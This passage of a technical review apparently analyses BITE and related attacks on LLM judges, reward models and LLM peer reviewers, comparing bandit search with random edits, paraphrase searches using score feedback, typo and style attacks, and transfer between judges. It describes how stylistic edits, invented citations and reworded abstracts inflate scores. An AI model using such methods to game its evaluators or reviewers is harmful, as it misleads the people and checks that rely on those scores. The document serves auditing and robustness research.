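To judge the gap in real units, we use a 9-point scale, where a gain can be as large as 8 points, so S = 8. We assume the noise stays within half a point either way, which gives R = 0.5, and allow a 5% chance of failure. On this scale, two edits of the same answer can't differ by more than 8 points, so the total regret over 25 rounds is at most 200 points.

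| Quantity, with no misspecification | Points over 25 rounds |
|---|---|
| Largest loss possible on a 9-point scale | 200 |
| Largest loss possible in the linear model (50S) | 400 |
| Bound if every context were identical | 378 |
| Bound in determinant form | 761 |
| Bound with the α stated in the theorem | about 82,000 |

The third row is a best case for BITE, whose contexts are nearly identical within one question. Summing the largest possible bonuses directly, with about three tries per edit, still gives a total nearly twice the maximum the scale allows.

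Misspecification makes the regret bound much worse. It adds about 2,490ζ to the determinant form of the bound, so a typical error ζ of 0.1 points adds 249 points.

More queries would help only at a scale that no outsider could afford. On one question, the determinant form drops below 2ST after about 7,700 rounds without noise, and after about 4.9 million with the noise assumed here. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their bound with two coefficients over 10,000 rounds, whereas BITE has 3,072 coefficients and 25 rounds.

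BITE's actual regret may be far below the bound, which has to cover judges and contexts much less favourable than the ones BITE meets. A bound above the ceiling is therefore not evidence that BITE searches badly, but it gives a tester no reason to expect LinUCB to beat random choice at this budget.

The theorem's α, about 58 with the same values and ζ = 0, would also change how the search behaves. In the simplified setting of the earlier worked example, an untried edit would have a total of 58, and an edit that had just gained the maximum of 8 points would have a total of 45. LinUCB would therefore try all eight edits before repeating any, and with gains of a few points it would keep rotating through them for nearly all 25 rounds. The determinant form allows a smaller α of about 10.8, but LinUCB would still try the other edits before repeating one unless that edit's first gain was more than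 six points. A tester who wants the search to react quickly to scores has to choose a smaller α and give up the guarantee.

Dropping the context would make a guarantee informative after far fewer rounds. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also analysed a UCB rule that keeps only an average for each arm. If seven edits each trail the best one by a point, and the noise is as before, their bound on total regret is about 163 points at any number of rounds. Always choosing wrongly would lose a point per round, so the bound becomes informative after about 163 rounds. The comparison with 4.9 million isn't exact, because the 163-round figure assumes that there is a clear gap between the best edit and the rest and that each edit's typical gain stays the same. Still, an auditor who pools results from several similar questions could run 163 rounds, but not 4.9 million.

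### When the linear model is wrong

Research on misspecified linear bandits began well before BITE, and some of its results are less favourable to LinUCB than Theorem 5.1 suggests. In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) proved that if an algorithm's regret is of order d√T on every perfectly linear problem, then its regret must grow in proportion to T on some problem where just one arm departs from the linear pattern.

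The argument starts with a linear problem that has about √T arms. To keep its regret low, the algorithm can try at least one of the poor arms only a few times. If that arm's true gain is then raised until it is the best, the algorithm still estimates from the other arms that it is poor, hardly ever tries it, and so misses the best arm in nearly every round. Plain UCB avoids this problem because it never uses one arm's results to predict another's. Its regret stays of order √(NT), where N is the number of arms.

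Separate coefficients for each edit partly protect BITE, because a bad result for Markdown doesn't lower the estimate for emoji. But LinUCB barely distinguishes between versions of one answer, so an edit's failure on one version can still cause it to miss a gain on another.

This example seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' statement that their measure of misspecification "covers" the results of Ghosh and colleagues. The algorithm rarely tries the arm with the large error, so the average error over the arms it tries stays close to zero while the true loss keeps growing.

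Ghosh and colleagues proposed testing for linearity first and then choosing between a linear rule and plain UCB. Their test samples one more arm than there are coefficients, so an equivalent test for a single BITE edit would need 385 results.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) studied linear models with small errors in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. If the model has d features and is never wrong by more than ε, a learner can find an option within roughly ε√d of the best after trying only slightly more than d options. Getting within about ε of the best can require trying nearly all of them. Over T rounds, the model's error adds regret of order ε√d·T, and they proved that no algorithm can do much better when there are about as many options as rounds.

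BITE has 3,072 coefficients, so √d is about 55, but Theorem 5.1 multiplies its error term by the full 3,072. The two aren't directly comparable because ζ is an average over the chosen edits, while ε is a limit for all edits. Still, the gap suggests that much of the theorem's error term comes from the method of proof.

Lattimore and colleagues also built an example in which ordinary LinUCB fails however small ε is, given enough rounds. The true coefficients are (1/2, −1/2). The first half of the search offers only the tiny contexts (ε, 0) and (0, ε), where an error of size ε can reverse the sign of the gain. LinUCB therefore estimates coefficients close to (−1/2, 1/2). In the second half, it must choose between (2, 1), which is worth about half a point, and (0, 0), which is worth nothing. It predicts a loss of half a point for (2, 1), so it picks (0, 0) every time. A larger bonus corrects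 this, but setting it requires knowing ε.

*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement. Its method runs several copies of a bandit algorithm, each tuned for a different level of error, and uses another bandit algorithm to choose which copy to follow. Each copy picks arms at random but favours arms predicted to do better. Regret is measured against the choices that are actually best, not those the linear model ranks highest. With K arms, the error term is of order ε√K·T, so for eight arms the √K factor is only about 2.8.

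Yang and colleagues call this approach impractical and say it is unclear whether it extends to separate coefficients for each arm. It appears to, because the K-arm version accepts any family of functions that turns a context into K predictions, and eight separate linear functions are such a family. A more serious obstacle is that Foster and colleagues assume the contexts don't depend on earlier choices, while BITE's contexts do. At T = 25, the method would also have to split its queries among three copies.

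*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) describes a simpler remedy, in which the algorithm returns to a safe policy when there is evidence that misspecification is raising its regret. An auditor could similarly switch to context-free UCB when LinUCB's gains fall behind, though 25 noisy results would rarely be enough to show that they had.

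Later work changes the assumption instead. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) cites a proof by Bogunovic and Krause that some loss proportional to εT is unavoidable when errors are only known to be at most ε. It then shows that LinUCB's average regret falls to zero if the linear model's error shrinks for options close to the best one. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) continues this line. Judges may not meet the condition, because scores can't go above 9 and this cap most distorts the largest gains, which come from the best edits. How far real judges depart from linearity has to be measured.

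### Edits that change later choices

In an ordinary bandit problem, a choice affects the immediate gain and what the learner knows, but not the situations the learner faces next. BITE's edits also affect those situations, because each edit produces a new answer that later edits may build on. The search is therefore a sequential decision problem, in which an edit's value includes the later gains it makes possible.

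The inequality behind Theorem 5.1 still holds, since it allows contexts to depend on the past. But regret is measured only against the other options in the same round. Suppose adding an emoji gains one point, after which no further edit helps. Adding Markdown gains nothing by itself, but padding the formatted answer then gains three points. A search that picks the emoji has zero regret in every round, because it always takes the best option available. It still ends two points below a search that adds Markdown and then pads the answer.

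BITE's pool reduces this problem, since one poor edit doesn't waste the rest of the query budget. But an edit that lowers the score by one point now and would allow a three-point gain later may drop out of the pool before BITE can build on it.

Newer theory covers some dependence between rounds. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) includes a bound for misspecified models whose contexts follow a Markov chain, so each context depends on the one before. The paper uses the same basic measure of regret, which wouldn't penalise the emoji choice either.

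Reinforcement learning does take later consequences into account, but it needs far more data. Lattimore and colleagues analysed a learner that can try any action from any state, as an auditor can with saved answers. The number of samples it needs is of order

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later gains count. Looking about three edits ahead corresponds to γ = 2/3. With 3,072 coefficients and an error of 0.1 on gains scaled between 0 and 1, the expression is about 25 million, before constants and logarithms. The model's error also has a larger effect, since the loss grows with 1/(1 − γ)², a factor of nine here. For a small budget, an auditor could instead test a few chosen pairs of edits in both orders.

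### Total gain and the best score

BITE's stated objective is to maximise the sum of the gains over all rounds, but Yang and colleagues judge it by the best score so far. If every edit applied to the latest answer, the gains would add up to the final score minus the original one, and the two measures would be closely related. But BITE draws the answers it edits from a pool, so the gains don't add up this way. If three different edits each raise the same answer from 5 to 7, the total gain is six points, but the best score has risen by only two.

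An auditor who wants to know how far style can push a score cares about the best version found. Bandit researchers call this the max K-armed or extreme bandit problem. *Max K-armed bandit* (2017) traces it to work by Cicirello and Smith in 2005 and warns that classical algorithms can do much worse than necessary on it. Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, defined the matching form of regret:

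$$\max_{k}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\le n}X_{k,t}\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\le n}X_{I_t,t}\Big]$$

X_{k,t} is the value arm k would give in round t, and I_t is the arm the algorithm chose in that round. The formula compares the expected highest value the algorithm finds in n rounds with the expected highest value from using the best single arm in every round.

The best arm for this purpose may have a low average. Suppose a tester applies every edit to the original answer. One edit always gains one point, and another gains three points a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise. The steady edit has the higher average, 1 against 0.6, so an ordinary bandit algorithm should come to choose it more often. But 25 tries of the erratic edit would have a 99.6% chance of producing at least one three-point gain.

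That advantage is real only if the variation comes from the rewriting. In that case, the helper model may produce a better version one time in five, and the auditor can keep it. If the variation comes from the judge, the three-point gain is a lucky score that may not recur. Searching for the highest score tends to select lucky ones, so an auditor should rescore the winning answer several times before reporting its score lift.

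Algorithms for extreme bandits don't fit LLM judges well. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) explains that a good algorithm should find the arm with the heaviest tail, the one most likely to produce very large values. Scores on a 9-point scale have no such tail, and several edits may reach 9. The standard theory also assumes each arm has a fixed distribution, but an edit's effect changes as the answer changes.

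In the simulations in *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021), an algorithm called ExtremeHunter had low extreme regret but seldom chose the best arm. The paper concludes that extreme regret is a poor measure over a limited number of rounds. An auditor therefore can't tell from a high best score which edit the judge is most sensitive to. Trying every edit the same number of times on the same answers would be a better way to find out.

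BITE's objective would be closer to its metric if the gain were the amount by which a new version beats the best score so far, or zero if it doesn't. These gains would add up exactly to the rise in the best score. But most of them would be zero, because an answer that starts at 6 can gain only three points over the whole search. An edit's expected gain would also fall each time the best score rose. That breaks the assumption of fixed coefficients, so Theorem 5.1 would not cover this version with ζ = 0.

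## Search experiments on LLM judges

BITE raised scores from every judge that Yang and colleagues tested, but picking edits at random from the same list raised them nearly as much. LinUCB's theoretical guarantees aren't useful at 25 rounds, so the main evidence for the bandit rule is its small advantage over random selection. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) used no bandit but showed the rewriting model the scores of its earlier attempts. Feedback seems to matter much more in that method than in BITE.

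### BITE's set-up and score lifts

Two of the five judges, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, are proprietary. The other three, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B, have open weights. All five date from 2024 or 2025, so newer judges may respond differently. The questions came from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

For pointwise judging, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write the starting answers. They wanted strong answers so that a higher score would be less likely to come from repairing a bad one. The judge writes feedback on an answer and then scores it from 1 to 9. The judging prompt mentions a rubric but doesn't include one or define the scores, so style may affect them more than it would with a detailed rubric.

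The average lift was 2.01 for Qwen3, 1.91 for DeepSeek-R1, 1.73 for Gemini, 1.36 for o3-mini and 1.35 for Llama. Yang and colleagues describe this as a rise of one to two points on a 9-point scale, but the averages seem to mix pointwise scores with pairwise verdicts, which use smaller scales. In their separate test of helper models, BITE gained 2.69 points from Qwen3 in pointwise scoring and 1.42 in pairwise. The midpoint is 2.06, close to Qwen3's average of 2.01 in the main results.

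The pointwise effect alone is larger than the headline suggests. Average scores rose from 6.35 to 8.55 on AlpacaEval and from 6.09 to 8.50 on Arena-Hard. In AlpacaEval's pairwise format, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the average rose from −0.83 to 0.27. If there were no ties, the win rate against GPT-4o rose from about 9% to about 63%.

These lifts can't be negative and are partly due to chance, because each is based on the highest of 26 noisy scores, including the original answer's.

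Yang and colleagues define success in two ways. Early in the paper, an attack succeeds if the edited answer outscores the original by any amount. In the detailed results, a pointwise score has to rise by at least one point, and a pairwise verdict has to flip in the attacker's favour. The definitions agree for pointwise judging if the judge returns whole numbers, but they can differ for pairwise judging. On Arena-Hard, an answer that moves from a clear loss (−2) to a narrow one (−1) has a higher score but still loses.

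The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 65%. In the detailed results, BITE's lowest rate is 65.0%, for pairwise judging on subjective AlpacaEval questions. Its pointwise rates on Arena-Hard are 95.8% for objective questions and 94.1% for subjective ones.

### Random choice among the same edits

Three simpler methods help explain where the lifts come from. In the first, a model rewrites the answer once to make it clearer. The second repeats that general rewrite for 25 rounds, using BITE's pool. The third, which is the most informative comparison, is BITE with LinUCB replaced by a random choice among the eight edits each round. The table gives each method's average score lift.

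| Benchmark, format and question type | One rewrite | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE | BITE minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pointwise, objective | 1.38 | 1.86 | 2.73 | 2.85 | 0.12 |
| AlpacaEval, pointwise, subjective | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 1.85 | 0.04 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise, objective | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.09 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise, subjective | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.09 |
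| Arena-Hard, pointwise, objective | 2.17 | 3.02 | 3.70 | 3.82 | 0.12 |
| Arena-Hard, pointwise, subjective | 1.25 | 1.66 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 0.09 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise, objective | 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.49 | 0.19 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise, subjective | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 1.61 | 0.15 |

Replacing LinUCB with random choice removes between 2% and 13% of BITE's lift. The success rates of the two methods are also close. On objective AlpacaEval questions scored pointwise, random edits succeeded 94.8% of the time and BITE 96.0%. The widest gap was on objective Arena-Hard pairs, where random edits succeeded 69.3% of the time and BITE 76.9%.

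BITE's advantage is probably real, though, because it has the higher lift in all eight rows. That would happen about once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good and the rows were independent. Yang and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences. If they tuned α on the same questions, that would exaggerate BITE's lead, which is already small.

Pointwise scores may be too close to the maximum to show all that LinUCB can do. In pointwise judging, BITE's answers ended at about 8.5 out of 9, and BITE gained 83% of the available points on average. Random edits ended nearly as high, so no rule for choosing edits could have done much better. Pairwise judging leaves more room for improvement. BITE gained about 60% of the available points on AlpacaEval pairs and about half on Arena-Hard pairs, and LinUCB accounts for 8% to 13% of the lift, compared with 2% to 4% in pointwise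 judging.

On AlpacaEval pairs, a difference of 0.09 corresponds to about 4.5 percentage points of win rate, which would matter to a leaderboard entrant. It would not matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether a judge is sensitive to style, because random edits would lead to the same conclusion.

Yang and colleagues also compared the two methods' final answers directly. They report that BITE was "unbeaten" in 90.88% of cases, counting ties as well as wins. The mean score difference was only 0.105, in units they don't specify. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, BITE won about 20% of the comparisons, tied 71% and lost 9%. Random choice would then have been unbeaten in about 80%.

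BITE also had a higher average lift than the prompt-injection and jailbreak baselines on all five judges, and it beat a gradient-based attack on two of three smaller models.

### The edit list, the pool and the rule

Most of the improvement over general rewriting comes from the edit list. In six of the eight rows, switching from a general rewrite to random edits raised the lift more than going from one rewrite to 25 rounds did. The clearest exception is objective Arena-Hard pairs, where random edits did slightly worse than repeated rewriting (1.30 against 1.33).

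The list probably matters so much because it builds in a good deal of knowledge about judges before BITE makes its first score query. A random draw from eight promising edits is much better than a random change to the text. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the search with any edits left out, so these results don't show how well a list without invented citations and claims of popularity would do.

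The pool's contribution is harder to isolate. Repeated rewriting gained between 0.19 and 0.85 more than a single rewrite, but that gain could come from making 25 attempts and keeping the best score, as well as from building on earlier versions. A useful control would apply 25 random edits separately to the original answer and keep the best result. If that did as well as random edits with a pool, combining edits would add nothing.

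The random-edit baseline still uses the judge's scores to manage the pool and pick the final answer, so the comparison measures only the value of using scores to choose edits.

There is also no comparison between LinUCB and a simpler rule. An auditor could try each edit once and use the other 17 rounds on the two or three that gained the most, or run UCB without a context. Either might match LinUCB. Without such a test, the gain of 0.04 to 0.19 points can be attributed to adaptive choice in general, but no part of it clearly to the 384-number context.

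### The value of context in QueryBandits

*No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside evidence on context from QueryBandits, a question-rewriting system. Using 17 question features as context, Thompson sampling averaged 76.6% accuracy over 16 test sets and LinUCB averaged 76.3%. EXP3 reached 75.6% without those features.

Adding features helped Thompson sampling, which fell to 72.2% without them, but hurt EXP3, which fell to 72.7% with them. This contradicts the abstract's statement that all the contextual bandits outperformed the plain ones on every dataset. The effect seems to depend as much on how well the algorithm handles 17 extra inputs as on whether those inputs are useful.

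The comparison between the bandits and fixed rewriting is less trustworthy. No single type of rewrite averaged more than 68.2%, about the same as leaving the question alone, yet EXP3 without features beat every fixed rewrite on all 16 test sets. Good choices can't explain this, because if a rule ignores the question and the questions come in random order, its expected accuracy is a weighted average of its options' accuracies and can't exceed the best one. The bandit runs and the fixed runs must have differed in something else, such as the questions they used. Comparisons among the bandits may still be sound if they all ran under the same conditions.

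Cho and colleagues also chose their questions to make rewriting useful. GPT-4o answered each question correctly in its original wording but got between one and three of five reworded versions wrong. When they used the original wording instead, the contextual rules mostly learned to leave the question unchanged.

Context features are more likely to help in QueryBandits than in BITE, where the context vectors hardly change during a search. If they add about a point in QueryBandits, they probably add less in BITE.

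### The peer-review case

Yang and colleagues also ran BITE on MLRBench, a benchmark for AI agents that do machine-learning research. The papers came from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini.

| Judge | Starting score | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
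| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

BITE came first with every judge, but random edits were again close behind. The lead ranges from 0.04 points for Llama to 0.32 for DeepSeek-R1, and it is larger than the standard deviation of both methods' scores only for DeepSeek-R1.

The judges differ much more here than on the chatbot benchmarks. BITE gained about two points from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini but half a point or less from the other three. Qwen3 had the highest average lift on the chatbot questions, at 2.01, but only 0.49 here. A judge whose scores are easy to raise on one task can be fairly steady on another, so an auditor should test it on the task it will perform.

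Yang and colleagues do not make clear whether BITE edited papers or reviews in this experiment. In the main text, they warn that authors could inflate the scores of their own submissions. In the appendix, they say they first generated reviews of the papers and that the task was to modify "a competent initial review" so that the judge would give a higher score. An author controls the paper but not the review, so a search that edits reviews would be weak evidence of what authors can do. It could matter to a reviewer who wants a system to rate the review highly, or to someone who can alter a review before another model turns it into a score.

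The edit list fits short answers and reviews better than papers, where converting the whole text to JSON or adding an emoji would be conspicuous. Whether the case study is evidence about submissions depends on which text the helper model receives, which readers can check in the released code.

Yang and colleagues also warn that attackers could lower the scores of competing work. They tested only increases.

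### A paraphrase search with score feedback

Kaneko leaves no doubt about the object of editing. The search changes only a paper's abstract, and an LLM reviewer then scores the whole paper. It works in five steps:

1. A rewriting model produces eight paraphrases of the abstract (K = 8).
2. An automatic filter removes those that differ too much in meaning or read too unnaturally.
3. The search puts each remaining paraphrase into the paper's source files and builds a new PDF.
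4. The reviewer model scores each PDF eight times, and the search averages the scores (N = 8).
5. The rewriting model receives earlier paraphrases with their scores, along with an instruction to write new ones likely to score higher.

After 32 repetitions, the search returns the highest-scoring abstract it has found. This takes 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 score queries per paper, about 80 times as many as a BITE search. That count excludes the first batch, in which each paraphrase gets only one score, so an early version that scores high by chance has an advantage over later ones.

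The rewriting model has to infer from the examples which wording the reviewer favours, with no list of edits and no bandit rule to choose among types of edit. Kaneko's two descriptions of this step differ slightly: in the text, the model is given the paraphrases from the previous step, while in the pseudocode it is given the eight best so far. The pseudocode version would work more like BITE's pool, because a good paraphrase stays available until better ones replace it.

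Kaneko ran the tests with the review instructions of five conferences, using 128 papers for each. The conferences had not accepted these papers, and the LLM reviewers scored them below half the maximum. Kaneko used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as reviewers and tried five models as the rewriter. The table gives average scores for four of the conferences. Kaneko ran Sonnet 4 both with and without access to the full paper, and the table shows the lower of the two results.

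| Conference and scale | Original | Plain paraphrasing | Search with Qwen 3 | Search with Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (1–6) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| ICML (1–5) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| ICLR (0–10) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| AAAI (1–8) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Plain paraphrasing gained 0.2 to 0.5 points. Kaneko's search gained 0.6 to 1.6 with Qwen 3, a small open model, and 1.7 to 2.2 with Sonnet 4. The choice of rewriting model therefore matters a lot in this search, whereas changing BITE's helper model made little difference. Kaneko's rewriting model does the learning as well as the rewriting, while BITE's helper only carries out edits that LinUCB has already chosen and is never given a score.

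Scores increased more when the same model paraphrased and reviewed the abstract. The difference was clear for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 and slight for Gemini.

For ICLR, Kaneko compared the LLM scores with those from human reviewers. The LLM reviewers scored the original papers 0.4 points lower than the humans did on average, but scored the versions from the search higher than the humans had scored the originals. No human reviewers scored the new abstracts, so this doesn't rule out that some were clearer than the originals.

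### Why feedback matters more there

The gap between plain paraphrasing and the search looks much larger than the gap between random edits and BITE. Part of the reason may be Kaneko's baseline, which generates as many paraphrases as the search does. He doesn't say whether it keeps the one with the best score. If he reports the average instead, some of the search's advantage comes from keeping its best-scoring paraphrase.

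A rough calculation suggests that the 0.4-point gain from plain paraphrasing may be an average. The best of 256 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the gain came from the best paraphrase, chosen by the search's own scores, the paraphrases' scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.14 points, noise included. That is very little on a scale that moves in steps of one or two points, even after averaging eight scores. However, the gain could also be small because the best paraphrase was scored again after it was chosen, which would remove the part of the gain due to luck.

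A fair comparison would generate 256 paraphrases without feedback, score each eight times, then rescore the best one. BITE's random-edit baseline is close to this because it keeps its best answer.

Feedback should also help more in Kaneko's search than in BITE. An instruction to paraphrase doesn't specify what kind of change to make, so most paraphrases should score about the same as the original. The rewriting model can learn what the reviewer likes only from the scores, whereas BITE's edit list provides many clues before the search begins.

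Kaneko's feedback is also better because it averages eight scores, which cuts the random error by a factor of about 2.8 if the errors are independent. BITE has only one or two scores per version. Kaneko's papers also started in the lower half of the scale, so their scores had plenty of room to rise. In BITE, random edits had already brought pointwise scores close to the maximum.

At AiraXiv's pace of 10.3 hours per review, the search would take more than two years, so an author would have to run it on another model instead.

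### Typos, synonyms and style changes

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer queries. They applied five established text attacks to ICLR papers and used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 as reviewers. To avoid searching a whole paper, they first had the model review the original, then edited only the passages that shared wording with the review. The edits included typos, synonyms, and changes to punctuation and style.

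Between 71% and 92% of the attacks succeeded, with an average of 25 to 69 queries. The threshold for success was low, since the sum of the eight aspect scores, such as originality, clarity and soundness, only had to rise by one point. The total rose by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points, or about 0.3 to 0.6 per aspect.

Typos did about as well as changes of style. With GPT-4o as the reviewer, the typo attack succeeded 90% of the time and the style attack 92%. Typos have no obvious way of making a paper look better, and chance could plausibly explain the result, since the search keeps the version with the highest of dozens of scores. Lin and colleagues found the increases statistically significant, but their test compares the selected high scores with the original ones, so it would tend to find an increase even if the edits did nothing. Style changes did need the fewest queries, at 25 to 32,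 so they may have a stronger effect.

### Transfer between judges

An attack transfers if text optimised for one judge also gets a higher score from another. Transfer determines whether an author can practise an attack on a public model, and whether an auditor can test a cheap judge in place of an expensive one.

When Yang and colleagues gave the final answers from successful searches to the other four judges, the attacks succeeded again at low and uneven rates. Answers optimised for Qwen3 transferred relatively well, but answers optimised for other judges transferred poorly to Qwen3. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest target. Qwen3 is still not a robust judge, because a direct search on the chatbot questions gained more against it than against any other judge.

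They suggest that other developers may have trained their models on Qwen3's output and passed on its preferences. This is unlikely for the Qwen3 version they tested, because its version number points to July 2025 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 came out that May. Earlier Qwen models could have had this influence, but the experiment doesn't test for it.

Kaneko reports that the attacks transfer substantially to other reviewers. The original papers averaged 2.7 across the five conferences, whose scales differ. After the search, the average rose to between 4.2 and 4.5 with the reviewer whose scores guided the search, and to between 3.2 and 3.8 with other reviewers, so 31% to 61% of the gain carried over. He concludes that the attacks exploit weaknesses the models share, and that keeping the reviewer's identity secret would reduce the risk but not remove it.

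The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Yang and colleagues count successes while Kaneko averages scores. Suppose edited papers gain two points from a second reviewer in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest. The average gain would be 0.8 points, about what Kaneko found for one of his three models, but the transfer success rate would be only 40%.

Yang and colleagues also make transfer look worse by including only answers that succeeded with the first judge, which sets that judge's success rate at 100%. Some of those successes were lucky scores, so the rate would probably fall even if the same judge scored the answers again. That part of the drop is not due to differences between judges. Kaneko's averages of eight scores are less affected by luck.

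The scale's limits could have a similar effect. If the second judge already gave the original answer a 9, no edit can succeed with that judge. This would be rare among Kaneko's papers, which he chose for their low scores.

The remaining difference may come from the edits. BITE relies heavily on formatting and tone, and the judges disagree about some of these features, so an edit that raises one judge's score can lower another's. Kaneko's search can only reword an abstract in ordinary academic prose. Several reviewers may well favour the same confident, specific wording, though he didn't analyse which changes raised the scores.

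One experiment could settle most of this. A tester would score the original and final texts several times with every judge, including the one that guided the search, and report the average lift as well as the success rate. Running BITE's edits and Kaneko's paraphrases on the same texts would show whether formatting transfers less well than wording. Until someone does this, an auditor shouldn't assume that a result from one judge applies to another, and a conference shouldn't rely on keeping its reviewer model secret to protect its scores.

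## Tests of trained reward models

Yang and colleagues ran BITE only on prompted LLM judges, not on trained reward models, and nobody appears to have published a bandit search on a reward model since. The evidence on reward models comes from fixed transformations, other kinds of search, and training runs in which a language model learns to raise its own score. Reward models often respond strongly to style in these tests, but some of their worst failures appear only under far more optimization than 25 rounds of edits.

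### How the bandit's task would change

A scalar reward model computes its score in one pass through the network, without sampling any text, so the same answer gets almost exactly the same score every time. That would remove the problem of lucky scores, so an auditor wouldn't need to rescore the winner. Gains would still vary, because the helper model rewrites an answer differently each time.

Most scalar reward models also have no maximum score, so they would allow a better test of whether LinUCB is worth using instead of random choice. In BITE's pointwise tests, the maximum score may have hidden LinUCB's advantage.

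An auditor who has the weights can run queries cheaply, and so could try each edit hundreds of times instead of three. The weights also stay frozen during an audit, so the judge is stationary until its developer retrains it. It would still be unknown whether gains are linear in the context.

### Putting gains on a common scale

The pairwise training loss doesn't change when the scores of both responses to a question shift by the same amount. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that this shift, b(x), can differ from one question x to the next. A score of 12 could therefore be excellent for one question and poor for another.

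BITE's gain already removes this shift, because it compares two answers to one question:

$$\big[r(x,y')+b(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y)+b(x)\big]=r(x,y')-r(x,y)$$

Here y is the answer before the edit and y′ is the answer after it.

Differences in spread don't cancel. Suppose that ordinary answers to a factual question have scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, and ordinary answers to a creative request have scores with a standard deviation of 4. A one-point gain is two standard deviations for the factual question but only a quarter of one for the creative request. Dividing every gain by one overall figure for the model would leave this mismatch in place. An auditor could instead sample about 20 ordinary answers to each question, calculate their standard deviation u(x), and give the bandit

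$$g=\frac{r(x,y')-r(x,y)}{\max\big(u(x),\,u_{\min}\big)}$$

The floor u_min prevents enormous gains on questions whose answers all have similar scores. With this change, a given α balances exploration and exploitation in roughly the same way on every question.

Researchers have used several other scales. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, rescaled each reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compared each answer with the average for ordinary answers to the same question. Tamber and colleagues used one mean and standard deviation per reward model, estimated across all their training questions. For its analysis of raw scores, *reWordBench* uses the logistic function to map them to the range from 0 to 1. This would be a poor choice for a bandit because it shrinks gains among high scores. A rise from 0 to 3 becomes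 a gain of 0.45, but a rise from 5 to 8 becomes a gain of less than 0.01.

The logistic function is more useful for reporting the result. For a reward model trained with the usual pairwise loss, σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)) is the model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the edited answer. A raw gain of 1 corresponds to 73%, and 3 to 95%.

### Fixed transformations

The 28 transformations in *reWordBench* fall into three classes. Controlled transformations apply templates, for example to add quotation marks around the text or spaces around punctuation. Naturalistic ones imitate everyday noise through paraphrases, typos and translation into Spanish and back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. One of these adds the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of an incorrect one, without changing what either program does.

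Most of the transformations apply to both answers in a pair. Quotation marks might reasonably lower an answer's score, but they shouldn't change which of two answers is better. The benchmark therefore measures how often a reward model still prefers the right answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

The tests covered seven reward models that output a number and three that pick the better answer, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. All ranked near the top of RewardBench, the benchmark that supplied the original pairs. Accuracy fell for small and large models of both types, often to below 50%. Of the seven models that output a number, the one with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations.

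A reward model can learn to rely on a solution's format when judging its correctness. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution has its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

These results can't be converted into a score lift, because BITE edits one answer and not its competitor, whereas most of these transformations change both. A reward model could add two points to every answer with quotation marks and still rank every pair correctly when both answers have them. Some transformations changed raw scores a great deal but hardly affected accuracy, so accuracy alone can miss a weakness that BITE would exploit.

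The same work tested a remedy that trains a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer y with human rating s and a paraphrase ỹ, the training loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+w\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term rewards agreement with people, and the second penalises any difference between the two versions. The weight w was 10. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the transformations.

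| Type of question | Standard, before | Standard, after | Consistency-trained, before | Consistency-trained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
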